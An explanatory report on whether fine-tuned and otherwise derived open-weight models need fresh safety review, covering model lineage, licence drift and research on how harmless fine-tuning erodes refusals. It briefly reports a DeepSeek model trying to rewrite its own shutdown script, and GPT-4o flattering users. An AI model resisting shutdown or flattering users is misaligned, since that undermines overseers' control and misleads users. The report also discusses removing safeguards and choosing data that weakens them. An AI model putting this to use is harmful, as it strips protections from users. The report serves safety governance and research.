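# Whether fine-tuned versions of open-weight AI models need their own safety review

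## What a safety review covers and what a derivative is

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers that a language model multiplies and adds to turn a prompt into a reply, and training adjusts them. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has about 117 billion weights, which take up 60.8 GiB and fit on a single 80 GB graphics processor. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, identifies a checkpoint exactly, because changing even one weight produces a different string.

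In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with their training data and code. Most open models come with only the weights, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Someone who downloads one can therefore change it freely without knowing much about what went into it.

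Developers also cannot recall a model's weights once they have released them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o ran only on the company's servers, so OpenAI could restore the previous version when outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Users can also switch off any filter that the developer ships with the weights.

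### Ways to make a derivative

A derivative, or fork, is a model that someone makes by changing another model's weights. Here, the base model is the one they start from, whatever training it has had, though engineers often use the term only for a model that has had no safety training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on the hosting site Hugging Face, similarly counts a model as derived if it was made by training, compressing or merging another model's weights, but not if it reuses only the architecture or code.

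The most familiar method is fine-tuning, which *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes as training a model further on "a smaller, tailored dataset". Full fine-tuning may alter every weight, and it produces a new checkpoint as large as the old one.

Training an adapter takes less computation than full fine-tuning. The modifier freezes the original weights, adds a small set of new ones and trains only those. *AdapterHub* (2020), an early framework for the technique, let people extract the new weights, publish them separately and attach them to the original model when using it. In a widely used variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the change to a large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix 8,192 numbers on a side, full fine-tuning adjusts some 67 million weights, while a LoRA adapter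 of rank 16 trains 2 × 8,192 × 16, or about 262,000. Adapters now dominate among models that generate text or images, while classifiers still mostly get full fine-tuning, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). An adapter does nothing without its base model, so any test has to run on the two together.

Merging needs no training. The modifier combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights. Even if each original model has passed a review, nobody has reviewed the merged model.

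Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight but 35 GB at 4 bits, so the smaller version runs on much cheaper hardware. Storing the weights in fewer bits rounds them, which changes nearly all of them slightly. OpenAI quantized gpt-oss before release, running the last stage of training with most of the weights at 4.25 bits each. When a volunteer quantizes somebody else's 16-bit model after release, the developer will have tested the model before its weights were rounded.

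In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student trained from scratch has none of the teacher's weights, so it is not a derivative in the sense above, but it may well have picked up the teacher's refusal behaviour, including its gaps. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem", because people further down the chain cannot tell where a model's safety behaviour came from. Hugging Face's guide to documenting models, *Model Cards*, lists four relations to a base model (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version), but not distillation. In practice, a model often descends from one model's weights and another's outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built distilled models on top of other companies' open models, and they carry those companies' licence terms. Such a student is a derivative of the model whose weights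 it started from, but its lineage, the chain of models from which it descends, is incomplete unless it includes the teacher.

Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counts 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 model on Hugging Face, over five generations. Eighteen of them are direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are compressed copies.

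### What a review tests, and on what

In a safety review, someone tests a model and decides from the results whether its risks are acceptable. OpenAI's review of gpt-oss is a convenient example because the company published much of it.

Part of the review covered dangerous capabilities, meaning knowledge or skills that could substantially help someone cause severe harm. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. One biology test had 108 questions about laboratory protocols with serious errors planted in the protocols. OpenAI described the failed result to the model and asked for the fix. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took the same test. Their median score was 42%, and every model scored lower. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below its "High" threshold in all three areas.

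Refusal of harmful requests is separate from capability, because a model may know how to do something and still decline to explain it. OpenAI sent the models requests for content that its policies forbid and had other language models grade the replies. It then combined such requests with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and gpt-oss-120b still avoided unsafe replies 98 to 99% of the time.

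A safety review also covers reliability, meaning whether the model does its intended job correctly. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 17% of four thousand short factual questions correctly and 78% incorrectly. It came close to the best closed models of the time on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, but OpenAI still wrote that the gpt-oss models are "not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease".

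Each of these results applies to one checkpoint, in one configuration, on one set of tests. The configuration is everything around the weights that affects the output, including the standing instructions, the tools, the filters and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. With the same weights, gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0 on HealthBench at the lowest reasoning setting, 55.9 at the middle one and 57.6 at the highest. Filters can have a much larger effect. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

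The choice of test affects the scores just as much. On requests for help with non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b had a perfect score in OpenAI's standard test set and 0.692 in a newer one, which OpenAI deliberately made harder by using longer conversations closer to real use. Both figures are presumably correct, so a claim that the model refuses criminal requests needs to specify which requests. The problem is worse for derivatives. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about how fine-tuning affected safety could change with the benchmark and with the evaluator that graded the answers. Fine-tuned models sometimes answered safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated graders could not judge reliably.

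### Who clears a model

Clearance is the favourable outcome of a safety review. Most open models have no official clearance. The duties that Chae and colleagues describe in the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier models are to document and disclose, and most open-weight models are not subject even to those, either because of an exemption for open-source releases or because their developers used too little computing power to reach the thresholds. "Clearance" can therefore mean a developer's decision to release, a regulator's acceptance or a buyer's approval, and an argument about whether a derivative inherits it quickly becomes confused if the parties mean different things by the word.

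Safety reviews most often inform the decision to release a model. Before it published the weights of its Inkling models in 2026, the American developer Thinking Machines Lab ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. That comparison is sensible for a developer deciding whether to publish, but it gives a hospital no reason to think Inkling is suitable for its wards. Another developer might also have assessed release differently, because *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI across several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

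A safety approval can cover one way of releasing a model but not another, even when the weights are identical. Under its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek approves hosted service and open weights separately, so a model cleared for hosting does not automatically qualify for open release, ChinaTechNews reported. The published weights do not include the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers, so the company tests without them every model it plans to publish, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business outlet Yicai.

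A regulator normally accepts a product with a stated purpose, such as a medical device, and the model is one part of that product. A buyer's approval is narrower still. A hospital or bank decides that a product is good enough for its own staff, data and tolerance for error. The regulator and the buyer may each rely on the developer's tests as evidence, but each makes a different decision from the developer.

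### The question, with an example

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer has tested the model much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, and states that it is not meant for diagnosis. A medical software firm downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on 100 million tokens of clinical dialogue and builds the result into a product for clinics. The new data equal 1/150,000 of the original training data. The firm now has a checkpoint the developer never saw, for a use the developer disclaimed. A clinic asks whether the model has passed a safety review.

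The firm could answer that its model has been through a safety review because the base model has. This argument, inherited clearance, has some merit. Nearly all of the derivative's knowledge came from the base model, and the firm lacks the developer's laboratory and outside testers. If the derivative is just a copy with the same hash under another name, there is no change to the weights for a new test to find. But fine-tuning can damage the base model's safeguards even when the data is harmless, and the firm may not notice. Henderson and colleagues described a hypothetical school app maker that unknowingly does this.

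The firm could also redo the safety review. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" to accompany each open model, with a notice that its safety findings apply "only to this specific release" and that anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations. Doing this for everything on Hugging Face would require an enormous amount of testing, and Casper and colleagues list the evaluation of thousands of models as an unsolved technical problem. But the proposal advises modifiers to spot-check key scenarios at a minimum, and its guidelines require a full re-run only after "significant modifications", so someone has to decide what is significant.

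The remaining answer is to match the review to the change. This is appealing because compressing a model is very different from retraining it on clinical dialogue, but it requires a rule for which kinds of change call for which tests. The obvious rule, that more training means more review, may be a bad one. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that adapter-style fine-tuning could preserve, degrade or improve safety, depending largely on the method and the base model, while the training settings that the study varied made little difference. For the medical firm, matching the review to the change might mean running new tests of refusals and clinical accuracy but relying on the developer's results for other skills, such as carrying out cyberattacks. The firm would still need grounds for believing that training on 100 million tokens of clinical dialogue had not changed those other skills.

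## How derivatives of an open model multiply

People who build on the medical firm's model may not know which model the firm started from or what it trained that model on. Suppose the firm publishes its fine-tuned checkpoint on Hugging Face. A volunteer compresses it to 4 bits per weight and uploads the copy under a new name. Somebody else averages the firm's weights with those of a storytelling model of the same shape, because the mixture writes more natural dialogue. A customer-service company finds the merged model, fine-tunes it on its own transcripts and publishes the result. The original developer has never dealt with any of these people. A user who looks for safety tests of the customer-service model may find only those that the original developer ran on its own model, three steps earlier.

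Developers can make most of these derivatives without asking permission. Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in 2025 and found that over 60% of the licences uploaders reported were permissive, meaning that anyone may modify and republish the model. Little over a year later, the site had more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the chipmaker's announcement that it had agreed to buy the site. Not all of the models added in that time are derivatives.

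### How the families grow

To rebuild the family trees, Laufer and colleagues downloaded the site's record for every public model. When an uploader names a parent, the record includes a tag with the parent's name and the relation, such as fine-tune or merge. They drew an arrow from each parent to its children. Most derivatives have one parent, so the arrows form trees. A merged model has several parents, and they kept only the first one listed when they measured the size and depth of a family.

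The trees are mostly broad and shallow. The study counted 191,072 fine-tuning links between a parent and a child, and nearly 120 million pairs of siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent. The average fine-tune therefore has about 1,250 siblings, so a few very popular parents must account for much of the total. About 21% of fine-tunes have a parent that is itself a fine-tune, and about 6% have a grandparent that is one too, based on the study's counts of longer chains. Some of these intermediate models come from the original developer, which may publish both a raw model and its own chat version. Some models are nearly 40 generations deep.

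Most of an open model's descendants can be far removed from the version its developer released, as in IBM's Granite 3.1 family. Of the model's eighteen direct children, only two had children of their own, and both were fine-tunes. The other 128 of its 146 descendants all came from those two. None of the thirteen compressed copies had any recorded descendants. This is typical, because people who want to train a model further normally go back to the full-precision weights.

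The ten largest families in the study grew slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levelled off. If a developer discovers a flaw after the rapid growth, most of the affected descendants already exist.

New derivatives also increasingly come from one family of models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and the derivatives labeled as built from them. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the starting point for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. A weakness common to the Qwen models could therefore affect most new derivatives, but so could an improvement in how Alibaba trains and tests them.

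### What a child inherits

Laufer and colleagues borrowed their method from genetics. They treated each model's record as its DNA, reduced it to a list of weighted terms and measured how much two lists overlapped. Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings (models derived from the same parent) resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes should leave each child closer to the parent than to its siblings, so the children seem to be departing from the parent in similar ways.

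A derivative can also have a different licence from its parent. Among 320,065 parent–child pairs, the licence changed in 15%, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones or "copyleft" ones, which let people modify a work if they share the result on the same terms. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has those conditions. The study suggests that some of these changes breach the parent's terms. Many may be careless, because an uploader only has to pick a licence from a list. Either way, anyone who reads only the derivative's page will not learn that the original developer ruled out some uses.

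The stated task changed in 23% of parent-child pairs, for example from generating text to classifying it. Child models also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English. A safety review that covered a parent's performance in thirty languages may be mostly irrelevant to a child that supports only one.

All of these traits come from what uploaders wrote, and a model's behaviour can change while its record stays the same, or the reverse. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) instead used test results, predicting a model's answers to benchmark questions by averaging the answers of its close relatives. They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual performance, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Among derivatives of one Qwen model, relatives were a fair guide to what a model knew but a poor guide to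 how well it followed instructions. The correlation was 0.612 for multistep reasoning problems, 0.433 for graduate-level science questions and 0.175 for following instructions.

That result comes from eighteen test models. In a second experiment, with 200 test models from many families, the gap was much smaller (0.480 for the science questions and 0.373 for instructions). None of the benchmarks measured safety. But declining a harmful request is a way of responding to an instruction, so the finding gives some reason to suspect that refusals are less stable than knowledge when people modify a model.

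### Who makes derivatives and what they disclose

*Economies of Open Intelligence* found that companies' models made up 69% of model downloads from Hugging Face up to 2022 but 37% in 2025, while the share for models from users with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. These figures include original models as well as derivatives, but few individuals can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most of the models they publish are presumably derivatives.

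Many people also get a company's model from an intermediary. Three groups that mainly convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the downloads of models created that year, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most downloaded of the original developers. The converted copies may behave almost exactly like the originals, but users are often running a file that the developer didn't test.

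Documentation gets shorter with each generation. In Laufer and colleagues' data, a parent's model card, the page that describes a model and its uses, was on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of around 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", probably because fine-tuning software writes the cards. Across the whole site, the median card had about 238 words, and a third of models had no card at all, although nearly all models with a recorded relative had one. Length is a crude measure, since a child's card can link to the parent's instead of repeating it, but an automatically generated card is unlikely to include results from new safety tests.

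Developers are also disclosing less about training data. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models with disclosed and publicly available training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and about 39% by 2025. The decline is probably real, but the way the study classified derivatives may exaggerate it. For each derivative, the study considered only the data added in the latest step, and recorded it as undisclosed if the uploader mentioned none. A quantized (compressed) copy, which often involves no new data, could therefore be recorded as undisclosed. Quantized models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, so this could account for part of the decline.

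For the medical firm's model, it is more useful to ask what the 100 million tokens of clinical dialogue contained. The base model's documentation cannot provide that information, and the volunteer who compressed the firm's checkpoint probably does not have it.

### How parentage goes missing

Nearly everything researchers know about these families depends on one field in the model card, where the uploader names the base model. An uploader can leave it blank or get it wrong. Laufer and colleagues could count only recorded relationships, and found roughly one fine-tuning link for every ten models on the site. Some of the remaining models are originals, adapters or compressed copies, but an unknown number are fine-tunes with no base model listed.

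Other researchers have had to work around gaps in the site's lineage data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used four trained annotators to trace the origins of 2,875 popular models through model cards, papers and code repositories, because the site's data often lacked this information. Tamura and colleagues looked up the parents of merged models in the tags and, where it existed, in a separate file of merge settings. About 60% of their 2,934 models were known fine-tunes or merges. The study classed the rest as "Other", which mixed originals with models whose lineage was missing or incomplete.

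Derivatives can be hard to find even when uploaders name the parent model, because a developer may publish several versions under almost identical names and modifiers may cite any of them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) therefore searched for near-duplicate names as well as each model's main name when looking for derivatives of popular small models. It found 2,688, all of which named a parent.

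One omission on a model card can hide a whole branch of a model's ancestry. If the person who merged the medical firm's model with the storytelling model lists only the storytelling model, the customer-service company can trace its model's lineage back through the merge without learning that it descends from a model trained on clinical dialogue. Anyone who later fine-tunes the company's model will inherit the same gap, however carefully they fill in their own card. Researchers can sometimes infer a missing parent by comparing the models' weights, but most people who download a model have only the card to go on.

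### Why the developer cannot fix the copies

A developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model after release cannot roll the model back the way OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such models as able to "spread irreversibly on the web". The first practical obstacle to fixing the copies is finding out who has them.

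A developer normally has no list of the people who downloaded its model. Hugging Face lets developers "gate" a model, so that users must accept conditions or share details such as an email address before downloading it. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that gated models account for only about 3.6% of downloads. Even for a gated model, the developer's list leaves out anyone who downloads a copy re-uploaded to another page.

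The developer also cannot patch the derivatives. It can publish a corrected version of the base model, but each existing derivative still contains the old weights or a modified form of them. The medical firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on the new version. The volunteer would then have to compress the firm's new checkpoint, and the person who made the merged model would have to redo the merge. If any of them has lost interest, their model and any built on it will remain uncorrected. An adapter is a partial exception because the user could attach it to the corrected base model, but it was trained to work with the old weights and may not behave the same way with the new ones.

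Deleting the original model does little to stop copies from circulating. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on image models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users organised to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. The advance notice seems to have given them time to do this. Hugging Face can remove models that break its content policy, but copies on other sites and private computers remain.

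### Models with their safeguards removed

Some people modify a model specifically to stop it from refusing requests. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reported that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 had labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. That is about 0.2% of the 3 million models on the site. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that one class of such models grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026.

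Counts from different sources can't be combined into a reliable trend because they depend on the search terms. A 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, gave a figure of about 7,000, which is higher than the count for July 2026 even though the number was almost certainly rising. Copies also matter because they can stay available after the original disappears. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) linked 12,360 repositories to safeguard removal, and 8,164 of them held repackaged versions of existing models.

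These labels also miss models whose uploaders removed the safeguards without advertising it, and models that lost some of their safeguards by accident. The second group may well be larger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and focuses mainly on highly motivated malicious actors. A safety review would do little to stop those actors, who would not submit to one, but it could help a company like the medical firm, which wants a safe product and has no label to warn it that its model lost safeguards.

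### How many derivatives matter

Reviewing derivatives is more feasible than a total of 3 million models suggests, because most of those models hardly matter. Many are near-duplicates that differ from another model only in format or in the rounding of their weights. Lambert and Brand leave out copies repackaged for use on personal computers, along with any derivative with five or fewer lifetime downloads. Even so, they attribute an odd spike in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past the filter.

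Use is also highly concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted at most one download per user per day, to reduce the effect of automated software, and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The excluded models made up over a million of the 1.88 million on the site but had only 2.4% of all downloads. The study also listed the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. Many appeared in more than one week, so the list had only 2,875 models, or 0.15% of the total, but they accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Some of these were originals, so there are even fewer popular derivatives. Reviewing a few thousand models would be expensive but conceivable.

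However, download counts can overstate or understate use. Automated testing systems may fetch the same small model repeatedly without anyone using it. As Lambert and Brand point out, a large deployment can count as a single download if the operator keeps its own copy, and some users get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope. A derivative that its maker never publishes does not appear in the figures. The medical firm could download the base model once, fine-tune it in private and sell the product to hundreds of clinics, and Hugging Face would record only one more download of the base model.

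## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety behaviour

Safety drift is a change in measured safety behaviour caused by fine-tuning for another purpose. For example, the medical firm's fine-tuned model may answer questions about making illegal drugs that the base model refused. This can happen even though the firm's clinical dialogue contains nothing dangerous and the firm did not intend to change how the model responds to dangerous requests. Measured safety can improve or worsen, but researchers have mostly studied the loss of refusals.

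Some people remove a model's safeguards on purpose, by training it on harmful examples or editing its weights, and they usually succeed. Studies of published derivatives don't always separate deliberate removal from accidental drift. For example, *Safety Direction Adapter* tested fourteen models from two small families and deliberately included some that were intended to be unsafe, so its overall results are weak evidence of how often safeguards are lost by accident.

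### The first evidence

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that harmless training could weaken a model's safety behaviour. They took two models with safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and trained each for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Afterwards the models complied with more harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety worsened more in some categories of harm than in others. Poorly chosen training settings could also cause safety failures, although *Efficiency vs. Alignment* later found that the settings it varied made little difference.

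*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a small selection of harmless examples could significantly degrade a model's safety. The study searched harmless datasets for the examples that most resembled harmful ones, either in the model's internal representations or in how they would change its weights. A person checking the data for dangerous material would have let these examples through.

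### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

A language model first learns from vast amounts of uncurated text, which gives it no safeguards. The developer then trains it on examples of good replies, some of which are refusals. Refusing is therefore a learned behaviour that depends on the same weights as everything else the model does, not on a separate part that checks each request before the rest of the model answers it.

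Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to make the replies in the new data more likely. For each example, the software computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability that the model would give the reply in the data. If p is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and if p rises to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. The software then changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The loss is calculated only from the model's replies to prompts in the dataset. If the clinical dialogue contains no dangerous requests, a change that makes the model less likely to refuse them does not increase the loss. If the same change also makes the model more likely to answer patients, the training will favour it.

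An experiment in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. Developers seldom publish their safety-training data, so the researchers built a safeguarded model themselves. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary dialogues and 7,774 harmful prompts, paired with the replies that Meta's own chat model gave to those prompts. A moderation model judged 3.33% of the new model's replies to a set of harmful requests unsafe. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 16,000 examples of summarising chat conversations, the figure rose to 29.67%. When they repeated the fine-tuning with safety examples equal to 3% of the data mixed in, the figure was 2.67%. A model can evidently learn to summarise chats without becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests. The first fine-tuned version seems to have become less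 likely to refuse because nothing in its new data reinforced refusal.

### Overlap between the safety data and the new task

Hsiung and colleagues mainly wanted to know why fine-tuning on some tasks weakens a model's refusals more than fine-tuning on others. They suspected that refusals are more fragile when the model's safety-training data resembles the data for the new task, because the model has then learned to refuse from a narrow range of examples and the new training uses similar ones.

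To test this, they turned every example into a list of numbers taken from the last layer of a model without safety training. They compared two lists, a and b, by cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For each new task, they picked the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task data, the 5,000 least similar and a random 5,000. They trained a separate model on each selection and then fine-tuned all three on the task.

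At first, about 7% of replies from each of the three 7-billion-parameter models were unsafe. After training on Alpaca, the share rose to 44.67% for the model with the most similar safety data, 41.33% for the one with randomly selected data and 39.67% for the one with the least similar data. The largest gap was 10.33 points, between 13-billion-parameter models after training on chat summaries (80.33% against 70.00%).

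These results support the hypothesis, but choosing less similar safety data prevented only a small fraction of the drift. All three smaller models went from about 7% to between 39% and 45%. The 10.33-point gap may also be an overestimate, because the larger models weren't equally safe at the start. Averaged over the four tasks in the study, they started at 16.67% with the most similar data and 10.33% with the least similar. The order was reversed in one comparison, which used openly harmful training data. The quantity of safety data seems to matter at least as much as its similarity. With all 7,774 safety examples, the smaller model reached only 32.33% after training on Alpaca.

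Fine-tuning on examples that resemble each other can also weaken a model's safeguards. The 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method identified as most harmful were mainly requests for lists, so Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters and took 100 random examples from a cluster of list requests. They found that fine-tuning on these weakened the safeguards more than the original 100 did. They think the model overfits when so many examples share a format. A dataset of clinical dialogue in which thousands of conversations follow the same pattern of question and advice might have a similar effect, but the study did not test one.

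### The geometric account

Training on something unrelated to safety, such as school mathematics, can weaken refusals, and overlap doesn't explain why. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically why one might expect such training to leave refusals almost untouched in a model with billions of weights, and then shows how this expectation can fail.

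A checkpoint can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight, and fine-tuning moves that point. The model's safety behaviour may be very sensitive to movement in a few directions and hardly affected by movement in the others. Some evidence for this comes from an earlier experiment that Springer and colleagues cite, in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, whereas changing a random 3% had almost no effect.

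The paper measures safety by how likely the model is to give the ideal reply to a safety-related prompt. For a small move, the loss of safety is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where Δθ is the list of changes to the weights, and F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's replies to those prompts respond to a change in each direction. If F is large in only a few directions, the loss comes down to about ½λδ², where δ is the distance moved in the sensitive directions and λ is how sharply safety falls off there.

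A random change to the weights would barely move the model in these directions. If d of the n directions are sensitive, the expected share of the squared distance that falls in them is d/n. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that share is one part in 70 million.

Fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, however, and its direction changes as it goes. A toy example with two directions shows why this matters. Let x be progress on the clinical task and y be movement in a direction that weakens refusals, and suppose the training loss is

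L = −x − bxy

Training moves each quantity at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss, so x grows at the rate 1 + by and y at the rate bx. At the start both are zero, so y isn't growing at all, and a check of the first training step would find nothing wrong. But as x increases, the training starts to push y as well. Early on, x is about equal to the training time t, which makes y about ½bt². Putting this into the safety loss, ½λy², gives

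λb²t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss of safety by sixteen. If the first step had already pointed partly in the y direction, y would have grown in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², and doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by only four.

The constant b measures how strongly progress on the task pushes the model in the sensitive direction, an effect Springer and colleagues call curvature coupling. In the medical firm's case, a model that has learned to sound like a doctor might gain more from answering every question than one that hasn't. If b is zero, y never changes and the model keeps its refusals.

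Springer and colleagues prove a general version, in which the loss of safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. They assume that safety is concentrated in a few sensitive directions, that the first training step barely moves the model along them, and that there is some coupling. The result could explain why some models seem stable for several steps and then fail abruptly. It also suggests that a safeguard that blocks only the initial sensitive directions may stop working, because both the training and the directions shift.

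The paper calls the loss of safety inevitable, but this is true only if the conditions hold. The theorem also covers only the early part of training and, in its simplest form, assumes that the base model's safety behaviour is already ideal. Most importantly, the paper doesn't measure the coupling in real models, because that would take too much computation. The assumption that a model has a distinct set of safety directions is also disputed. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that changes affecting safety cannot be neatly separated from changes affecting capability.

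Springer and colleagues tested part of the theory. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets, using both adapters and full fine-tuning. Another model rated the harmfulness of their replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 1.11. Full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised this to 1.76, while 100 examples chosen with He and colleagues' approach raised it to 3.70. Both sets were the same size, so the difference must come from which examples they contained.

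Results with adapters were more mixed. Training on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63 but left Llama's at 1.10. Llama's score also stayed at 1.10 after adapter training on chat summaries. The paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but the two Llama runs are exceptions.

The researchers also tested whether an overlap score, which combines the final change in the weights with an estimate of F, could identify the damaging datasets without safety tests. For full fine-tuning it mostly could, although it missed the selected Alpaca examples. For adapters, the score had no clear relation to the damage. Most derivatives that generate text use adapters, so a firm couldn't yet rely on such a score instead of testing its model.

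### What happens to real models

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on ordinary fine-tuning, from tests of 100 models. Some were medical and legal fine-tunes already in wide use. The rest were controlled adaptations of open models, tested alongside their base models, which makes it easier to attribute a difference to the fine-tuning.

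Harmless fine-tuning produced large changes in measured safety, but not in a consistent direction. Models frequently improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the general-purpose and domain-specific tests gave substantially different results. This makes the changes harder for a cautious buyer to allow for than a consistent decline would be. For example, the seller of a legal model could truthfully report that its safety score had improved, even though the model would do worse than before on a test the seller hadn't run.

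Some of this disagreement may be noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes in procedure can alter a fine-tuned model's score. The tests also measure different things, so a model can become better at refusing to help with a crime and worse at recognising dangerous legal advice. According to *The Fine-Tune That Erased the Alignment You Inherited* (tianpan.co, 2026), a blog post for engineers, the Center for Democracy and Technology's companion report *Out of Tune* says that models fine-tuned for a domain can drift in long, task-specific conversations, which tests based on single questions don't cover.

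Seth and colleagues measured one kind of drift, the loss of refusals, in a more tightly controlled experiment. They trained adapters for four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, using one pass through harmless data in several domains. For each model, they averaged the refusal rates from seven tests. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Base model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
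|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the sixteen fine-tuned models refused fewer requests than before, and the other did not change. The training domain partly predicted the size of the drop. Mathematics had little effect on refusals in any of the four models, while general instructions reduced them a lot in all four. But training on code left one model almost unchanged and cut another's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. Even the mathematics result may not hold more widely, given the damage that training on 100 mathematics problems did to the smaller Qwen model's safety behaviour in Springer and colleagues' experiment.

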